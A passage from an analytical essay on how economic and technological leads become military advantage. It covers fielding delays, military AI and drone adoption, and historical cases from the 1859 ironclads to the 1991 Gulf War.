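| Rivals (richer first) | Military share of output | Ratio of outputs | Ratio of military spending |
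|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | 7.5%, 40% | 12 | 2.3 |
| India and Pakistan | 2.3%, 2.9% | 10 | 7.7 |
| China and Taiwan | 1.7%, 2.1% | 23 | 18 |
| United States and China | 3.1%, 1.7% | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Israel and Iran | 7.8%, 2.1% | 1.8 | 6.5 |

Only Ukraine comes close to matching the military spending of a much richer rival. Its 40 percent excludes financial military aid, which SIPRI counts as the donor's spending. Pakistan and Taiwan spend a slightly higher share than their larger neighbours, but far too little to equal them in total spending. In the last two pairs, the richer side also spends the larger share, which is the opposite of what the paradox predicts.

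These pairs are a rough test. India also arms against China, and the United States has commitments on several continents, so neither sets its budget with only one rival in mind. Taiwan may rely partly on American help. SIPRI converts spending at market exchange rates, which can understate how much a low-wage country gets for its money. Adjusting for this would probably put China's forces closer to parity with those of the United States, though China would still be devoting a smaller share of its output to them.

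Looking at changes over time avoids some of these problems. China's military spending grew by 62 percent between 2016 and 2025 but was 1.7 percent of output in both years. The American share fell from 3.4 to 3.1 percent over the period, so the United States did not respond to China's growth by devoting more of its output to its military. India raised its spending by 39 percent and Pakistan by 19 percent. Pakistan's military spending fell from 3.2 to 2.9 percent of output, whereas in the model a follower should raise its share when its rival grows richer.

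Ukraine's share, by contrast, rose from 3.7 percent in 2016 to 40 percent in 2025, and Taiwan's government has pledged to work towards 5 percent by 2030. Plausibly, budgets roughly follow output in ordinary years, as in the constant 5 percent of the three-year example, and the paradox of power applies when a country thinks it may lose everything. An economic lead would then buy a proportional lead in arms during peacetime, and the follower would make up part of the difference once war looked likely or had begun.

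## How long new technology takes to reach fielded forces

Troops fight with the weapons that have already reached them. Before a civilian or laboratory technology is useful to them, engineers have to adapt it to military conditions, officials have to test and buy it, factories have to make it in quantity, and soldiers have to learn to use it. The armed forces may also need new doctrine, the accepted ways of organising and fighting. The time all this takes, called the fielding delay, is often longer than the technological lead.

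### When a lead disappears on the way

Suppose the follower gets a technology L years after the leader. The leader's forces need D1 years to field it and the follower's forces need D2. The leader's forces then have it to themselves for

military lead = L + D2 − D1

If a follower develops a technology three years after the leader and both need ten years to field it, the leader's troops get it in year 10 and the follower's in year 13, counting from when the leader developed it. The leader still gets a three-year military lead, even though the follower's engineers caught up in year 3. A delay that both sides share only postpones the lead. If the follower needs just six years to field the technology, its troops have it in year 9, a year before the leader's.

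A follower can often field a new technology faster than the leader did, because it can copy a finished weapon and avoid the leader's mistakes. Even if both sides take equally long, the delay carries risks for the leader, since war may come before the technology reaches its forces, or a newer technology may make it obsolete.

If the technology keeps improving, the lead-ratio formula still works with the military lead in place of L:

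lead ratio in the field = 2^((L + D2 − D1)/T)

Suppose performance doubles every year and the follower is six months behind. If both sides take equally long to field improvements, the leader's forces have systems 1.41 times as good as the follower's. If the leader takes 18 months to field each improvement and the follower takes six, the follower's forces have systems 1.41 times as good as the leader's. The faster the technology improves, the more performance the leader's forces lose to a given fielding delay.

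### From the laboratory to the unit

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones to show what delays the fielding of new technology. The first obstacle is technical, because a drone has to recognise targets despite smoke, decoys and jamming, using a processor small enough to carry. The best object-detection models that run on such processors perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

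Testing can take years after a system first flies. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter for the US Navy, first flew a year after the contract, but the Pentagon spent six more years developing and assessing it. The table gives this and three other cases from Steckler's paper.

| System | Start | In use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD missile defence | Contract, 1992 | First system in the field, 2008 | 16 years |
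| MQ-8C Fire Scout | Contract, 2012 | Approval for operations, 2019 | 7 years |
| F-16 fighters for Ukraine | American agreement, May 2023 | First jets arrive, August 2024 | 15 months |
| LUCAS attack drone | Contract, summer 2025 | In combat against Iran | Under a year |

Both short delays involved designs that already existed. The F-16 had been flying for decades, but Ukraine still needed several more months before it could use the jets consistently. The maker of LUCAS copied the Iranian Shahed drone, so in this case the United States was following Iran.

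The Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative in 2023 to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Procurement caused much of the trouble. Officials told Steckler that the programme had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and most of those delivered were Switchblades, at about $100,000 each.

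Production was another limit. American rules restrict Chinese parts in weapons, and one manufacturer said that doing without them costs 100 times as much. The civilian AI boom can even slow military production, because builders of unmanned ships compete for engines with companies that want to use them as generators for data centres.

A force can also buy a technology and barely use it. In 2014 the US Army began pairing Apache helicopters with the older Shadow drone, which took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Some units deployed without their Shadows, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. During fighting with the Houthis of Yemen in 2024, a US warship captain who was unsure about using an AI software update in combat put off installing it.

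Steckler expects a total war to remove most of the political and bureaucratic obstacles, but not the shortage of parts or the need to reorganise units. Rushing can also make equipment less reliable. The United States put the B-29 bomber into production during the Second World War before finishing its tests, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire.

### Money and reorganisation

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sets out a general theory of who adopts a military innovation and how fast. As Steckler summarises it, adoption depends on money and on how much an armed force has to change internally, which Horowitz calls financial intensity and organisational capital. An innovation is less of a financial burden if it also has a civilian market, because civilian buyers share the cost of developing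 it. It is harder to absorb if it threatens existing careers and chains of command.

If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich powers can keep their lead. If it is cheap but disrupts those habits, a smaller or newer force may overtake them. If it is both expensive and disruptive, few countries adopt it, and the first to master it keeps the advantage for a long time.

Horowitz's main example of the last kind is the aircraft carrier. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. A navy that wanted to fight with carriers had to pay for the ships and their aircraft, train pilots, and let aviators take over work that had belonged to gunnery officers. Britain put naval aviation under the Royal Air Force, and by the Second World War it had fallen behind Japan and the United States. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, an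 American think tank, points out in *Losing the War of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that British aircraft technology was among the most advanced at the time, and he blames culture and bureaucracy for the loss of the lead. In terms of the formula, Britain's rivals made up for their lag with a shorter delay.

Very few navies have built large carriers, and the United States has stayed far ahead in them since 1945. This fits the theory, although it is easy to assume in hindsight that a navy that failed was badly organised. The theory is more useful if one can measure in advance a force's ability to change, which Horowitz tries to do using indicators such as research spending.

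### What electricity did to armies and navies

Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power* (2023), study what happens when a general-purpose technology reaches the armed forces, a process they call a general-purpose military transformation. They expect it to affect many military activities at once, to take decades, and to work partly by making civilian industry more productive and so able to make more arms. Armed forces backed by a strong civilian industry should therefore gain the most.

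The evidence comes from electricity. Inventors produced the electric dynamo in 1866 and the transformer in 1886. Armies and navies got searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of their guns, rather than the rays of destruction that writers of the time predicted. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had radio sets in 1900. Navies first used radio in war in 1904 and 1905, when Russia fought Japan, but the Royal Navy's global network was still patchy by 1914. Aircraft began to carry radios in 1916, and Germany did not fully equip its air force with them until 1938, fifty years after Hertz's demonstration.

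The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority on board. Armies also had trouble keeping skilled staff. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

Electricity's military effect through industry came even later. American factories did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, but electric motors then made mass production much easier. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

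Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry made the difference. The Russian military trained scientists, subsidised domestic firms and had good electric mines. In 1904 it was the first to jam enemy radio in combat. But Russian industry depended on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments, and the First World War cut off these imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted detailed Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

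Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. Ding and Dafoe argue that neither general poverty nor a backward military culture can explain the failure with electricity, because either would have held back submarines too.

The comparison is clever, but it covers only two countries, and its evidence on timing depends on the starting date. Ding and Dafoe contrast electricity's long delay with the quick spread of submarines, from the first modern one in 1900 to large fleets in all leading navies by 1913. If radio is also counted from 1900, when the British fleet first had it, the Royal Navy took 14 years, about as long as submarines took to spread. Their claim about breadth seems safer, because it doesn't depend on the starting date and no single purchase could have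 electrified the Russian army.

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows the same timetable, starting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, the long wait could last until around the 2050s. That estimate already looks too late for some uses. The Pentagon's Maven system combines intelligence from many sources to find targets. According to an official whom Steckler cites, image recognition raised its output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. In 2026 the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its war with Iran. Steckler notes that this did not bring strategic success or change how American forces fight, so the slower timetable may still hold for reorganising a whole military.

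### Invention and diffusion in a war

Ding's 2024 book, which five scholars review in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), makes the same kind of argument about whole economies. Ding argues that great powers overtake one another by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, and that who invented it or who dominates the newest sector matters much less. Germany had the star chemists of the late 19th century, but the United States applied basic chemical processes and machine tools more widely. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread further through the American economy and produced the productivity boom of the 1990s.

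A country can lead in inventing AI and still have less industry to mobilise for war than a rival that uses AI in more of its factories. The benefit may also arrive after the war. If a technology takes 30 years to raise output, it will not help a country produce more shells in year ten, even if it eventually makes that country the richest. An army may also adopt AI more slowly than its country's banks and factories, because competition forces firms to change, while an army may go decades without a serious test.

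Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, finds the history persuasive but doubts that Ding's theory helps with decisions, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the possibility that AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. Ding's theory relies on a broad supply of engineers who adapt the technology to each use. If AI can do that work, a country short of engineers may not have to wait for its universities to train more.

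### The case for faster adoption

Drezner and Horowitz have both suggested that general-purpose technologies narrow military gaps, because private firms develop them and sell them widely. This argument is stronger for software than it was for dynamos, because software can be copied without a factory. Horowitz added that the cost of computing could still price most countries out of the best AI. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that rivals don't have to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract the capabilities of the public models those systems rely on.

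AI could also shorten the delay for hardware. Suppose a weapon takes four years of design and paperwork and six years of physical tests, factory work and training. If AI makes the design and paperwork ten times faster, the total falls from ten years to 6.4. If it also halves the time for the rest, the total falls to 3.4 years. If only the leader used AI, and only for design and paperwork, a six-month technological lead would become a military lead of about four years. But if the follower gets the same AI six months later and uses it just as well, the military lead would be only six months.

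Some evidence suggests that AI can save time and labor in office work. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that nine writers in an Army corps used AI to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

New AI models have been slower to reach staff. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the latest models be ready for its use within 30 days of public release. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), a supplier's ability to meet this target is now a primary criterion for buying models. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) adds that officials must report deployment speed monthly.

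GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini. In June 2026, ChatGPT was expected to join in early July (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It arrived almost two months late, on August 31, along with Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was never added. Its maker, Anthropic, wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. A federal judge later ruled against the Pentagon's actions.

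For a user who needed ChatGPT, the delay was therefore nearly nine months. If a rival were six months behind in AI but approved its models in one month, its staff would get an equivalent model two months before that user got ChatGPT. The actual loss was smaller because Gemini was available throughout. By August, more than 1.7 million people had used the platform. This delay doesn't describe combat systems, since officials don't intend the models on GenAI.mil for combat. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) dates agreements with eight AI companies for classified networks to May 2026.

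### Drones in Ukraine

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. According to Steckler, it can now take as little as two weeks. One soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Fielding weapons after so little testing makes sense when they are cheap, but it would be reckless with fighter aircraft. If 3,000 drones that cost $1,000 each turn out to be useless, the loss is $3 million, less than the price of one Patriot interceptor.

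The drones have changed quickly as a result. When jamming cut the radio link between pilot and drone, units began to steer drones through long fibre-optic cables. Others added AI guidance, which lets a drone continue to its target after losing contact and in one case cost about $300 a drone. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Xen and Creedican report in *The Arsenal of Autonomy* that the better infantry teams now reach targets more than 50 kilometres away with small drones, twice as far as a year earlier. Xen is an anonymous American veteran who has fought alongside Ukrainian forces, so the account draws on frontline experience but is hard to check.

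Even in Ukraine, senior leaders at first resisted both small piloted drones and fibre-optic ones because they looked primitive, and Russia gained an early advantage. Training pilots is also still a bottleneck. New pilots need about three months to become minimally effective, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025.

Ukraine's experience partly contradicts Ding and Dafoe's argument about domestic industry, since its drone makers still depend on Chinese parts. A country can apparently rely on another country's industry as long as the supplier keeps selling. But Ukraine's drone makers could lose their suppliers, as Russia's electrical industry did in 1914.

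Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that the American gap in adopting military AI comes from institutions rather than technology. The drone figures fit this view. By Scharre's count, the United States has 140 times Ukraine's economic output, but Ukraine makes four million drones a year and the US Army is acquiring 50,000, one-eightieth as many.

### Cheap weapons against a stronger force

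Scharre wrote his article in June 2026, after 39 days of fighting between the United States and Iran. American forces dominated the air, but Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and killed seven American service members. Iran's government survived and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz. Scharre concludes that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the gap between strong and weak forces, and that the United States will not regain the kind of lead it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons.

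He argues that success depends more on which military adopts a tool first than on which country develops it first, because AI now spreads faster than armed forces can absorb it. He also cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, in which the average gap in military technology between the two sides was less than three years. A gap that small would reverse if the leading side took a few years longer than its opponent to field new technology.

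The strongest figures supporting Scharre's view are about cost. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million by his estimate, and the Shahed drone it shoots down costs $35,000 or less, so the defender pays over 100 times as much as the attacker. But this ratio partly results from slow adoption. According to the Council on Foreign Relations report *The Iran War’s Hard Lessons*, the United States had no low-cost drone defences in the field when the war began. Ukraine was already using interceptor drones that cost as little as $1,000 and shooting down more than 90 percent of Russia's Shaheds. With interceptors like these, the defender can pay less per shot than the attacker. The gap between strong and weak could then widen again, at least until the drones improve.

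Small drones may also be less effective elsewhere than they are in Ukraine. Justin Bronk, an expert on air power, argues in Foreign Affairs that they have been so effective there because neither side controls the air and both face fixed lines with small infantry units. A force that could bomb the drone teams and their supplies might suffer much less from the drones. This objection applies less to long-range drones, since Iran kept launching them while American aircraft controlled its skies.

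Scharre wants tighter controls on chips and on the copying of models, which might extend an American lead from three months to 18 and give the armed forces more time to adopt AI. The extra time would help most with software and cheap drones, which a determined force can field in weeks or months. For a weapon that takes as long to field as the Fire Scout did, the lead would end more than five years before the first unit could use it.

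## What past wars and arms competitions show

The historian Paul Kennedy thought wealth had decided the wars between great powers since about 1500. In a passage quoted in *Understretch*, a chapter on the limits of economic power, he wrote that "victory has always gone to the side with the greatest material resources". If he was right, a rich country can still win after long delays in fielding weapons, because its wealth will eventually decide the war.

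### Does the richer side win?

Simple counts of wars don't show that the side with more resources always wins. *The Poverty of Statistics* (Ludvík, 2015) examined nine conflicts between great powers over 160 years. The state with the larger military budget before the war won six of them, and the state with the larger peacetime army won four. Coin flips would pick at least six of the nine winners about a quarter of the time. But Kennedy meant the resources that coalitions mobilise during a long war, to which prewar budgets are a poor guide.

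The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the usual measures of strength, such as population, troop numbers and military spending, predict winners little better than chance. He thinks this is because they leave out force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its resources. By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had worked out what he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover, and move in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy. Commanders hold reserves and defend in depth. An army that fights this way offers few targets, so better weapons gain much less against it than against an army in the open.

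Biddle tested this on data about wars, battles and weapons. Theories based on numerical strength or technology failed most of the tests that applied to them, while his own passed most of its tests. However, none of the data sets records how armies fought, so he had to rely on stand-ins such as an army's nationality. This makes the statistics the weakest part of his case.

His two battle studies are more persuasive, because he chose battles that his rivals' theories should have explained easily. In March 1918 the Germans attacked with few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, but still broke through shallow British defences. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British had many tanks and aircraft and far outnumbered the Germans, but a deep, well-hidden German defence stopped them.

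Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, objects to how Biddle tested material strength. Biddle compared the size of each side's resources with the ratio of casualties, but that ratio measures how well soldiers fight rather than how many there are. A large, poor country may lose ten soldiers for every enemy it kills and still win. Beckley used income per head instead, in a study of hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, and found that the richer side consistently fought better, soldier for soldier. With income controlled for, culture and education no longer made a significant difference, and democracy seemed to make armies fight worse.

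Beckley and Biddle disagree less than they seem to. Beckley argues that development gives a country both better equipment and more skilled troops, because a rich country can afford to train with expensive weapons and has plenty of technicians and managers. The Soviet Union, by contrast, kept much of its equipment in storage because the engines of its T-62 tanks wore out after 500 hours or less. Biddle could accept all of this and still hold that skill matters more than equipment in a given battle.

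### Output times output per head

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, turned the argument into a measure of national power. Total output exaggerates the strength of poor, populous countries, since most of what they produce goes to feeding, policing and serving their own people. He therefore multiplied output by output per head:

power = output × (output / population)

If two countries have equal output, but one has 10 million people and the other has 40 million, the first is four times as powerful by this measure. In 1850, by the figures in Beckley's earlier article, Britain had half of India's output and four times its income per head. The measure puts Britain ahead by 2 to 1, which fits the fact that Britain ruled India at the time.

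Beckley found that this measure predicted the outcomes of disputes and wars involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than the usual gross measures. When he substituted it for the measures of power used in recently published studies, it improved the fit of most of the studies' models.

If a new technology raises a country's output by 10 percent and its population stays the same, its power under the formula rises by 21 percent, because output enters the formula twice, so every lead ratio is squared. This is not a safe forecast for the first years of a lead, however. Income per head in Beckley's data reflects decades of accumulated schools, roads, factories and administration, and a country that became 10 percent richer last year has not had time to build those.

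Beckley's formula can also fail badly. The 1938 figures in *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) can be used to check it against two wars. China had 1.4 times the output of the Japanese empire but less than half its income per head. The formula makes Japan stronger by about 1.6 to 1, and Japan did overrun much of China. Germany and the Soviet Union had about equal output, but Germany was more than twice as rich per head. The formula therefore makes Germany 2.3 times as strong, yet Germany lost to the Soviet Union.

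Harrison explains both results with a mechanism that Beckley's formula leaves out. When a poor country faces a massive attack, its factories switch to weapons and have nothing left to sell to farmers. The farmers stop selling food, and the cities and the army go hungry. This happened to Russia in the First World War, and China's economy also disintegrated when Japan attacked. The Soviet government avoided this in 1941, partly because its procurement system left farmers unable to withhold food from the towns, and partly because of Allied aid.

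### Allied and Axis output

The Second World War is the best evidence for Kennedy's view. The table gives Harrison's output ratios for the great powers, grouped by their 1942 alliances.

| Year | Allied output / Axis output | Soviet output / German output |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
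| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

Germany and Japan won most of their victories before 1942, despite a ratio of at least 2 to 1 against them. Harrison attributes this to surprise, speed and the skill of their armies, and thinks economics became the main factor once they had failed to win quickly. But the first column makes the early victories look more remarkable than they were, because it counts the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies from the start. In Harrison's figures for 1940, Britain's output without its empire was only about half the combined total for Germany, Austria, Italy and the part of French output he assigns to the Axis.

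Once all the great powers were fighting, the Allies turned their economic lead into arms effectively. Between 1942 and 1944 they produced about 2.5 times as much as the Axis overall. They made 2.6 times as many combat aircraft, 3.1 times as many guns, 4.7 times as many tanks and 5.5 times as many major warships.

The paradox of power shows up only in part in the Second World War. In 1943 Germany spent 70 percent of its national income on the war and the United States 42 percent, as one would expect of a poorer country fighting for survival. But Japan spent only 43 percent and Italy 21. Multiplying each country's share by its output gives the Allies a lead in military spending of a little over 2 to 1, close to their lead in output.

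By Harrison's figures, economic output explains the war as a whole better than it explains the eastern front, where most of the German army was fighting. In 1942 and 1943 Soviet economic output was about 70 percent of Germany's, yet from 1942 to 1944 the Soviet Union built 77,500 tanks to Germany's 35,200. It moved 44 percent of its national product from civilian to military use in two years, it standardised its weapons, and its allies sent supplies. German industry kept improving its designs and began to adopt mass production only in 1942–43.

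The best weapons did not decide this war either. In Harrison's judgement, Germany made most types of weapon better than the United States did, though the United States was the richest of the powers. The quality of German and Japanese forces delayed their defeat and forced the western Allies to build up a lead of about 3 to 1 before they could be sure of winning. This is what we would expect from a contest over the sum of capabilities when one side has better units and the other has many more.

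### Which rivalries become wars

All these tests have a selection problem because they cover only wars that somebody chose to fight. If one side is obviously stronger, the other usually gives way, and no war enters the data. Beckley argues that wars therefore tend to occur between sides closely matched in some combination of strength and resolve. A materially weaker side that fights often makes up for its weakness by caring more about the result.

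Suppose there are 100 rivalries. In 80 of them, the stronger side would win a war 90 percent of the time. In the other 20, the sides are nearly equal, and the stronger side would win 55 percent of the time. If every rivalry led to war, the stronger side would win 83 of the 100. Now suppose that only 5 percent of the lopsided rivalries and half of the close ones lead to war. The stronger side would then win about nine of the 14 wars, or 65 percent. A researcher who saw only the wars would conclude that strength matters much less than it does, because the data would leave out the 76 lopsided rivalries that ended without a war, probably on terms that suited the stronger side.

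Selection can't explain every bad prediction, because governments also misjudge their chances. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won more than 70 percent of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945. A government that knew it had a one-in-three chance of winning would seldom attack, unless it thought waiting would be even worse. Many governments must have overrated their strength, and a country with impressive new weapons may be especially likely to do so.

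The four cases below have their own selection problem, since historians remember them because the weapons were famous. Their advantage over the statistics is that one can follow each lead from its beginning and see what its holder did with it.

### French ironclads, 1859

In November 1859 France launched *Gloire*, the first sea-going ironclad, a wooden ship covered with iron plates about 12 centimetres thick. Thirteen months later Britain launched HMS *Warrior*, which had a hull made entirely of iron. *Gloire* entered service in the summer of 1860 and *Warrior* about a year after that. In between, France had the only sea-going ironclad in service.

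By 1862 Britain and France each had 16 ironclads built or under construction, and the British ones were generally larger. Britain smelted about four times as much iron as France and had more yards that could build with it. Most of the French ironclads still had wooden hulls. The Royal Navy was clearly ahead before the end of the decade.

Britain had let France go first more or less on purpose. In 1858 the navy's surveyor, who was responsible for ship design, advised that a country with such a large fleet should not introduce a costly new type of warship until a rival forced it to. The advice proved sound for Britain, which had the most old ships to lose, but it depended on British industry's ability to catch up quickly.

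The French lead frightened the British public and helped persuade the government to build expensive coastal forts, but France gained nothing obvious from it. A growth model in which the follower stays a fixed time behind the leader does not fit this case, because Britain overtook France. A contest model fits better if it counts only the new ships and assumes that each country's iron industry determined how many it could build.

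Britain and France did not fight, so nobody knows what *Gloire* could have done to a wooden fleet in 1860, but the American Civil War gives some indication. On 8 March 1862 the Confederate ironclad *Virginia* destroyed two wooden Union warships in an afternoon. The Confederates' large local lead lasted only one day. The Union ironclad *Monitor* arrived that night, and the next day the two ironclads fought for hours without either sinking the other.

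### HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906

Britain went first the next time, with HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in December 1906. It carried ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of its predecessors. Germany commissioned its first equivalent, *Nassau*, in October 1909, so Beckley counts the copy as taking three years.

*Dreadnought* was the only ship of its kind for its first 18 months in service. By the time Germany's *Nassau* was ready, Britain had seven, counting battlecruisers, which had similar guns but less armour and more speed. Germany kept up its programme despite the British lead, switching to the new type and starting four large ships a year. In 1909 an alarmed British government ordered eight at once.

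When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, a ratio of 1.7. Britain had more mainly because it was spending about twice as much on its navy as Germany, which also had to pay for one of the largest armies in Europe. Being first to build such ships had little to do with it, since Britain's three-year technological lead had ended almost five years earlier.

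The British and German fleets met in full strength only once, at Jutland in 1916, where Britain had 37 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers and Germany had 21. If the ships were equally good and fought to the finish, Lanchester's square law predicts that Britain would destroy all the German ships and keep about 30 of its own. Britain actually lost three battlecruisers and Germany one, because the German admiral turned away when he saw what he was facing. The square law describes that battle poorly, but it explains rather well why Germany avoided a decisive one. The German fleet spent most of the war in harbour, and the British blockade continued.

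A contest model based on numbers also fits this case. Each side raised its spending largely because the other did, and the odds changed much less than the budgets. A growth model would correctly put Germany three years behind in 1909, but it would leave out the German army, which limited the number of ships.

The case can't show whether Britain was wise to be the first to build battleships with many heavy guns. American and Japanese designers were already working on such ships, so the Royal Navy's older battleships would have lost much of their value within a few years whatever Britain did. Going first at least meant that Britain was never behind in the new type, as it had briefly been in 1860.

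### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so for four years only one country had the most destructive weapon yet made. If only the best capability mattered in war, the United States should have dominated completely during those years.

During the monopoly, the American stockpile was much smaller than it appeared from outside. The table gives its size, from figures the US government has since declassified, and later estimates of the Soviet stockpile.

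| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |

Even these numbers overstate what the early arsenal could do. The bombs were stored as parts, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. In mid-1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them, all at one base in New Mexico.

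American planners knew roughly how many bombs they would need. By September 1945, air force officers had listed 66 Soviet cities as targets and put the ideal stock at 466 bombs and the minimum at 123. The 1947 war plan Broiler required 34 bombs for 24 cities, but the country had 13. In 1948, the plan Halfmoon required the entire stock of 50 bombs for 20 cities. Its successor, Trojan, required 133 bombs for 70 cities. The United States probably did not have that many until some time in 1949, the year its monopoly ended.

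Even enough bombs to carry out the plan might not have been enough to win. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that if every bomb reached its target, Trojan would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent and kill as many as 2.7 million people. The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and it thought the attack would do little to stop Soviet troops from advancing into Western Europe and the Middle East.

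The ratio contest function can give badly wrong results here. If only bombs count as effort, the Soviet effort is zero, and the formula makes the United States certain to win from 1945 on, even with two bombs. But bombs were only one part of American strength, and the Soviet Union had a very large army in the middle of Europe. The planners' estimates imply that the United States would have needed more than 133 bombs to win with bombs alone.

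The two atomic bombs dropped in August 1945 helped end the war with Japan, though Japan was already close to defeat and the Soviet Union attacked it in the same week. The effects of the American atomic monopoly on the Soviet Union are difficult to see. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, and the United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though none were equipped for atomic bombs. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade the following May, after the Western airlift had shown that it could supply the city.

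A growth model describes the nuclear stockpiles surprisingly well, with the Soviet Union following the American path about four years behind. The Soviet Union had about 50 bombs in 1952, as the United States had in 1948, and its totals for 1950 and 1951 were also close to the American figures from four years earlier. Because the American stockpile was growing so fast, the United States still had 17 times as many bombs in 1952. Its advantage in numbers was therefore most useful in the few years after its monopoly ended and before the Soviet Union could reliably strike back at American cities.

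Explaining what the United States did with its nuclear lead requires a contest model with a threshold, but there is too little evidence to test one. The bomb may have deterred a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but only if Stalin was considering one. The case also cannot show what a government would do with both a nuclear monopoly and a thousand bombs, since no government has ever had both.

### The Gulf War, 1991

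In the Gulf War, unlike the other three cases, the side with the lead fought a large battle while still ahead. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began bombing Iraqi forces on 17 January 1991, attacked on the ground on 24 February and stopped fighting 100 hours later, with Kuwait free.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had roughly 4,000 tanks in and around Kuwait, and the American units facing them had about 2,000 M1s. The coalition's lead was in the quality of its equipment, which included satellite navigation, thermal sights that worked at night and through smoke, aircraft that could track vehicles on the ground, and 42 F-117 stealth bombers. Iraq could not have built any of these in a few years. Even richer rivals needed a long time to develop such weapons. The F-117 entered service in 1983, and China's first stealth fighter followed in 2017.

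The losses were very uneven. About one in every 3,000 soldiers the coalition deployed was killed in action. According to Beckley, the best forecast available before the war overestimated American losses by a factor of three, and most forecasts were more than ten times too high.

Many people concluded that technology had won the war, and some called it a revolution in military affairs. The tank battles support this view. American rounds went through Iraqi T-72s, a Soviet design, from up to 3,700 metres away, while rounds that T-72s fired from under 500 metres often failed to damage an M1. The two designs entered production within ten years of each other. This is close to the special case of Lanchester's equations in which the weaker side cannot destroy enemy units, so its numbers make no difference.

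Biddle disagrees, and a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF (2013) shows that the argument continued two decades after the war. He accepts that the technology mattered but argues that it produced such results only because Iraqi units made basic mistakes. They dug poor positions, failed to post guards who could warn of an attack, and coordinated badly. He notes that the US Marines also did well with older equipment, and that many Iraqi units survived the bombing and some fought back.

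To separate the effects of technology and tactics, Biddle used a computer simulation of 73 Easting, a battle in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed Iraqi armour. With the forces and tactics of the real battle, the Americans lost 2 armoured vehicles in the simulation. When Biddle kept the American technology but gave the Iraqis tactics that met the standard of the modern system, American losses rose to an average of 48.3.

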